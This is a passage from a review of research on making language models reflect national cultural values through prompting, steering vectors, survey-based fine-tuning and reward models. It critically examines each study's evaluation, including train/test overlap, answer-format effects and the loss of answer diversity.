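Removing the profiles lowered DyCAC's score by 0.19 points, and removing the memory lowered it by 0.15. These drops add up to more than the full system's gain of 0.24, so each part adds more when the other is present, and the gain can't be divided cleanly between them. DyCAC scored 0.09 points above the plain model without memory and 0.05 above it without profiles. The profiles therefore seem to matter at least as much as the memory, but a difference of 0.04 is too small to rank them. MetaMind, a rival method that tracks mental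 states and doesn't use Hofstede's scores, reached 3.72.

Even the loss of 0.19 doesn't show that Hofstede's country scores helped, because removing the cultural part also removed the estimate of the speaker's own style and the instructions about tone. An instruction to phrase demands as suggestions could help in almost any negotiation. A version with λ set to 1 would use only the observed style, so comparing it with the blend would show whether the country scores add anything. Dai and colleagues found that the blend did better than a single best-fitting country, but the single-country version also lacked the observed style.

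The profiles may follow the tone of a conversation more than the speaker's culture. In 70.4 percent of the conversations, the country with the highest weight changed more than twice. In the paper's example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a character's profile is close to that of the United States when the character talks about one person going free, and it becomes more collectivist as the talk turns to cooperation. Responding to such changes is useful, but the character's culture has stayed the same.

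### Steering vectors and the two axes of the map

Researchers can also bypass the prompt and change a model's hidden states directly. A steering vector is a direction in these lists of numbers that separates two kinds of text. To find one for secular values, researchers run the model on many dilemmas, once with the secular choice attached and once with the traditional choice. They subtract the second set of hidden states from the first and average the differences. While the model works on a new question, they add a multiple of this vector:

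new hidden state = old hidden state + α × steering vector

For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.5), and the vector were (0.4, −0.2), then α = 0.5 would give (0.4, 0.4). A negative α pushes the model the other way.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used this method to try to move models along each axis of the cultural map separately. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the map's ten questions into two-option dilemmas about family, work and law, and kept 600. They built the vectors from half of the dilemmas and tested three small models on the other half, calculating each model's position from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

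Moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio, the movement along the other axis divided by the movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean perfect control.

| Model | Vector alone | Vector with a country profile in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

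At a ratio of 0.75, moving a model two units towards self-expression also moves it 1.5 units along the secular axis. This makes it hard to match the values of a society that is secular but emphasizes survival.

Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also related in people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But this means that one axis accounts for only about 22 percent of the variation on the other. Many countries depart from the pattern, and a steering method needs to be able to move a model to their positions too.

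When Dang and colleagues combined vectors with a prompt, the vectors still brought the models much closer to some countries. The table gives the models' distances from India in map units.

| Model | Default | Prompt naming India | Prompt with a survey profile | Profile and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

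These results show that the researchers could move a model to a position they had already specified, but they provide little evidence of what the models had already learned. The survey profile lists typical Indian answers to the same ten questions that determine the map position, such as that God is very important and that abortion is rarely justifiable. The researchers also chose the α that brought each model closest to India's real position on a separate set of dilemmas. When the prompt only named India, the models hardly moved.

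The profiles contain at least one probable mistake. The method picks the option nearest to the national average, yet the Mexican persona is "Not at all happy". That would be correct only if the average Mexican answer were close to the bottom of the scale, so the researchers may have read the scale backwards.

The dilemmas also measure some of the values better than others. Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people to answer both the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. The answers were significantly related for six of the ten questions. But the correlation for trust was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in the survey tended to choose the less trusting options in the dilemmas.

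Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test. Gemma's fell from 60.8 percent to as low as 53.0 percent with a profile and vector, and Qwen's fell from 73.4 to 70.0 percent. A user might get answers that fit the national average better but are more often factually wrong.

### Testing whether users benefit

None of these studies asked people from the target countries to use an adapted model for their own problems. To test whether adaptation helps users, researchers could recruit people in one country and show them replies with and without it, unlabeled and in random order. The users would judge which advice they could act on, and a follow-up could record what happened when they acted on it.

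The analysis should report separately on people whose views are far from the national average, such as secular Egyptians, because the adaptation could give them worse advice. The test should also include a version that asks the user a question about their situation before it answers, as Dev and colleagues recommend. If that version did as well as the adapted one, the survey scores would be unnecessary for this purpose.

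## Training a model on survey data and checking what else changes

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones by training it further on a small set of examples. To fine-tune on a survey, researchers turn each question into a prompt and a population's answer into the reply the model should learn. They might train one copy of a model to answer "Strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, and another copy to answer "Disagree". They often freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter, for each culture.

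### From survey answers to training examples

A questionnaire contains very little text to train on, so the first projects used language models to produce more. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 World Values Survey questions. GPT-4 rephrased each question in five ways and made two versions of each rephrasing by swapping in synonyms, which gave 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions. Each new question kept the original answer, so a filter was meant to remove any whose meaning had changed. Fifty people rated the similarity of old and new questions at 4.60 out of 5. But in one of the paper's examples, making one's parents proud became bringing them "vanity", which is a different goal.

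Li and colleagues trained nine versions of GPT-3.5, one per language, for about $6 each. The Arabic version was trained on the average answers of Jordan and Iraq. The researchers tested how well the models detected hate speech, offensive language, spam and similar content in 59 existing datasets with 68,607 texts. The trained versions beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on average and roughly matched GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained about half as much. Adding 1,000 generated questions instead of 500 made the results worse.

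These tests share no questions with the survey, which is a strength, but recognising spam has little to do with values. The gain may also come from the trained versions answering more often. The original GPT-3.5 sometimes responded that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while the trained versions usually gave a clear verdict.

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) generated training data from conversations instead of paraphrases. GPT-3.5 played both Lily, an English-speaking character, and a partner from another culture, such as Abdul. The two discussed a question from the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center's surveys, and the prompt included the attitude the survey had found in the partner's culture. GPT-4 then extracted the partner's opinions and removed those that were irrelevant or contradicted the survey, and the researchers used clustering to remove near-duplicates.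 They obtained 41,000 training examples for eight cultures from about 4,100 survey items.

In the training examples, the answer "Strongly agree" comes from the survey, but GPT-3.5 added the explanation that pleasing one's parents is a sign of respect and love. Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so the model learns measured attitudes mixed with unverified explanations from GPT-3.5. The trained models beat GPT-4 on 26 content moderation tasks covering five cultures, came close on the others, and matched Hofstede's scores better than GPT-4 did. Participants who used them to learn about a culture also learned more and were more satisfied than those who used GPT-4, though all the models in both projects are now old.

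### Learning from simulated social interactions

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, left the survey answers out of the training examples. Their method imitates how people pick up a culture by watching others and receiving explanations:

1. GPT-4 adapts social scenes to a country, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou.
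2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters, each with a private goal. Their instructions describe the culture in terms of Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map.
3. GPT-4 filters out poor conversations, and a model labels the intention behind each turn, such as showing humility to someone of higher status.
4. A smaller model learns to write each character's lines and to explain the intentions.

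Liu and colleagues tested the trained models by having them answer 44 World Values Survey questions in the role of 1,000 respondents from each of five countries. They compared the distributions of answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

| Country | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
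|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.596 | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.592 |
| Germany | 0.672 | 0.494 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| United Kingdom | 0.627 | 0.551 | 0.422 | 0.444 |
| Mexico | 0.539 | 0.463 | 0.451 | 0.439 |
| Japan | 0.572 | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Average | 0.601 | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.488 |

Six of the seven models improved, though Mistral 7B improved by only 0.005. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, but after training it was still further from the survey than Qwen2.5 7B had been before training. Switching from Llama to Qwen, even without training it on the survey, would therefore have helped more than training Llama.

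The results suggest that training a model on conversations can change its survey answers even when the conversations don't contain those answers. However, the training data aren't fully independent of the test, because the cultural map in the characters' instructions is calculated from World Values Survey answers.

### Training and testing on the same survey

Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with CultureLLM, because CultureLLM was trained on the data they used for testing. This kind of overlap is the main difficulty in judging survey-trained models. If a model has been trained on how Germans answer a question, a better score on that question shows only that it can reproduce the answer. The model may have learned nothing else about Germany and may give a German user the same advice as before.

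Testing on new respondents doesn't solve the problem. Two random samples of Germans answer a question in much the same way, so a model that has memorised the first sample's answers will also do well on the second. Researchers have four better options:

- **Held-out questions.** They should leave out whole topics, since a model trained on trust in neighbours can partly guess the answers about trust in foreigners.
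- **Held-out countries.** A model trained without Danish data has to work out Danish answers from what it knows. If Sweden is in the training data, copying the Swedish answers may be enough, so the test should also score that shortcut.
- **A different instrument.** Someone who trains on the World Values Survey can test on the European Social Survey. CulturePark's test on Hofstede's questionnaire was of this kind, but that questionnaire performs poorly even with people.
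- **Conversation.** Researchers can check whether the model's advice changes along with its survey answers.

On any test, the trained model should also beat a trivial rule that ignores the country, such as always giving the most common answer in the training data.

### Adding narrative text

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-examined CultureLLM's approach with newer models and ten cultures. They trained one adapter per culture and tested every adapter on every culture's offensive-language data. If the Korean adapter had learned something specific to Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than the other nine adapters. They found no such pattern in Llama 3.1 8B when they trained the adapters on survey data alone.

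They summarised this in a distinctiveness score. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score on that culture's texts by the best score any adapter achieved on them, then averaged the ratios across cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, the ratio is 0.9. If the ratio for Turkish is 0.8, the average of the two is 0.85.

They then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of short situations that illustrate social norms. The table gives the distinctiveness scores and the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as mathematics and biology.

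| Training data | Distinctiveness: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | MMLU: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
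| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone make cultures more alike and that narratives consistently make them more distinct. In the table, however, only combining the survey with NormAd made cultures more distinct for all three models. Using all three sources made cultures less distinct for Gemma and Qwen than using the survey alone. The survey with NormAd also raised Llama's score for detecting offensive language from 29.6 to 40.9, but hardly changed the other two models' scores.

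The distinctiveness score also has a serious flaw. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, because each would tie for the best score on its own culture's texts. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its adapters are well specialised or that they barely differ. The original comparison of every adapter with every culture is more informative than this summary score.

The evidence that the models lost knowledge is mixed. Llama scored 45.4 on MMLU before any training and an average of 42.8 after training on the survey. Scores varied widely between adapters. With an earlier version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, they ranged from 19.7 for the Turkish adapter to 48.7 for the Bengali one. A model that had forgotten every fact could still score about 25 by guessing randomly among the four options, so Gemma's score of 8.1 suggests that it had stopped answering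 in the required form, as Adilazuarda and colleagues also suspect. Llama's increase to 52.6 probably has a similar explanation, because training on stories about etiquette wouldn't teach it subjects such as biology.

Answer format also affects the cultural results. For the version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, survey training reduced unusable replies from 20.1 to 14.7 percent and raised the offensive-language score from 23.8 to 27.2. Some of the apparent cultural learning is therefore better compliance with the instructions.

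### Closer to the survey, but less varied

A model can also come closer to people's answers by giving everyone the same one. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries to 31 World Values Survey questions. They then told the models to answer as other respondents from those countries, whose region, age, sex, education, class and marital status they described. For questions with ordered options, they measured the similarity of two answers as

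similarity = 1 − |first answer − second answer| / (number of options − 1)

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if not. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers a model gives for people from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

Training raised every model's alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. The table shows how variety changed when the training data included all 14 countries.

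| Model | Diversity, before | Diversity, after | Options used per question, before | Options used per question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 37.9 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

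After training, Gemma gave nearly everyone the same answer to a question, regardless of country. When Zhang and colleagues left the United States and Australia out of the training data, the diversity of its answers fell to 0.5.

The way alignment is scored encourages a model to always give the majority answer. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question, 40 percent answer no, and nothing in their profiles helps predict which. A model that answers yes for a random 60 percent of them matches the real person in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of cases. A model that always answers yes matches in 60 percent, so it gets a better alignment score even though it never expresses the minority's view.

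The human diversity of 37.9 also means that two people from different countries have an average similarity of 62.1. This is a baseline for alignment, because it is the score for predicting a person's answers from those of a random person in another country. Llama 3 scored 68.0 after training on data that excluded the United States and Australia, only about 6 points above that baseline.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the loss of variety, that models anchor to the majority, is incomplete. The models trained on all 14 countries settled on one answer, but they chose the most common human answer in only 48 to 58 percent of cases. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much", while 53.8 percent of people said "Trust somewhat". One possible cause is that the researchers chose training respondents for the variety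 of their answers, so the most common answers in the training data may have differed from those in the population.

The test probably also exaggerates the flattening, because it ran at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. A model that correctly estimated that 55 percent of Nigerians and 70 percent of Americans would agree with a statement would answer "agree" for both countries, so its diversity on that question would be 0 even though its estimates differed. Checking the probabilities of all the options would show whether the variety had really gone. Training clearly changed something, since the untrained models gave more varied answers on the same test, but some of that variety may have been error.

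In most of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons most active on these questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. They suspect that training concentrates cultural differences in a small part of the network, but they don't claim to have proved the cause.

### Improving some groups at the expense of others

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used a held-out question and still found large side effects. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education. For each group, they asked models how important God is in a member's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and used Wasserstein distance to compare 100 answers with those of real people. They then trained two models, each on the five groups it had matched worst, using only those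 groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

The five groups farthest from Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, were all American. Training it for 14 minutes on fewer than 1,200 examples reduced its distance from them by 16.8 percent. The five groups farthest from Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, were all Chinese, and training increased its distance from them by 13.9 percent. The next table shows how the distance changed for the groups that were not in the training data.

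| Groups outside the training data | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| China | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovakia | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| United States | +6.3% | −13.5% |

Averaged over all 58 groups outside the training data, neither model changed significantly. This average does not show that Bielik's average distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50 percent. The percentage looks especially large because Bielik started close to those groups. Its distance rose from 0.173 to about 0.25, still below its distance of 0.288 from Americans before training.

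Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as evidence that it learned transferable cultural patterns. But Bielik improved on only six of the 12 other American groups and got worse on the other six. They also give a simpler explanation, that training raised Bielik's answers for every group. Higher answers were a better match for religious Americans and Slovaks but not for the Chinese, about half of whom choose 1 on this question. A single test question can't show whether other topics would follow the same pattern.

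### Training on one country's values

*LKValues* attempts something broader for Sri Lanka. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed. They used GPT-5 Mini to identify these values in Sri Lankan news stories and turn the stories into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. They machine-translated the situations into Sinhala and added 50,000 general Sinhala instructions to the training data.

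The test has a different format from the training data, which makes memorisation less of a concern. It consists of 1,000 items in English and Sinhala, each with two statements, and the model must decide whether one, both or neither is justifiable. Full training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.610 to 0.863, and its accuracy in Sinhala from 0.491 to 0.801. Training an adapter for Aya Expanse 8B lowered its accuracy from 0.734 to 0.569.

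Before training, 18.2 percent of Qwen's answers were unusable, compared with none afterwards. Its accuracy before training was 0.610 overall but about 0.75 (0.610/0.818) among usable answers, so about half of the improvement could come from answering in the right format. The general Sinhala instructions may account for some of the rest, since Muthugala and colleagues report results only for the mixture. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.953 without any of this training, so the test may depend more on general ability and knowledge of Sinhala than on Sri Lankan values.

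The majority rule also leaves disagreement among the volunteers out of the data. A value that 51 percent of them endorsed counts as Sri Lankan, and every training example treats its value positively. Tamil speakers could take part in the survey, but the training data has no Tamil examples.

### Cultural errors in reward models

Developers also train chatbots with a reward model, which scores candidate replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce the higher-scoring ones. The chatbot can therefore learn cultural mistakes from the scores. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test with 8,576 sets of four replies, covering ten cultures. The reward model has to pick the one suitable reply in each set. The best model scored 76.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Questions about values, which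 come from the World Values Survey, were harder than those about cultural knowledge, language or safety.

Zhang and colleagues edited some replies to find out what the scores depend on. In one version they changed the cultural content, and in others they removed the name of the culture, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model could learn to mention Japan more often without giving advice that suits a Japanese office any better.

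They also trained reward models to write down culturally relevant criteria before judging. This raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. But a rival method trained on the same data reached 75.5 percent, so most of the gain probably came from the data. Results on the test predicted how well chatbots trained with 17 different reward models performed on other cultural tasks, so the test is useful for choosing a reward model before an expensive training run.

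### A before-and-after test

A developer who wants to train a model on, say, Japanese survey answers should compare at least three versions: the original model, one trained on the Japanese answers, and one trained on the same questions in the same format but with another country's answers. If the third version improves on the Japanese test as much as the second, then the second has learned how to answer surveys rather than anything about Japan.

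| What to measure | How to measure it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target country | Use topics left out of training, and a second survey | The gain appears only on questions the model was trained on |
| Distances from other countries | Name each country in turn and report countries and social groups separately | The average is stable, but some groups are now further away |
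| Spread of answers | Record the probability of every option and compare it with people's answers | One option gets nearly all the probability where people disagree |
| Factual knowledge | Give a standard knowledge test and count unusable replies separately | Accuracy falls among the usable replies |
| Replies to situated questions | Ask for advice in many wordings and have people from the country judge it blind | Survey answers change, but the advice doesn't improve |

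For the last test, the judges should also rank the values that matter in each situation, as Re³Culture's participants did. One request could be the question about disagreeing with a boss, asked once with no details and once by an employee who says her office values blunt debate. A model that recommends waiting for a private moment both times is applying the national average despite what the employee said about her office.
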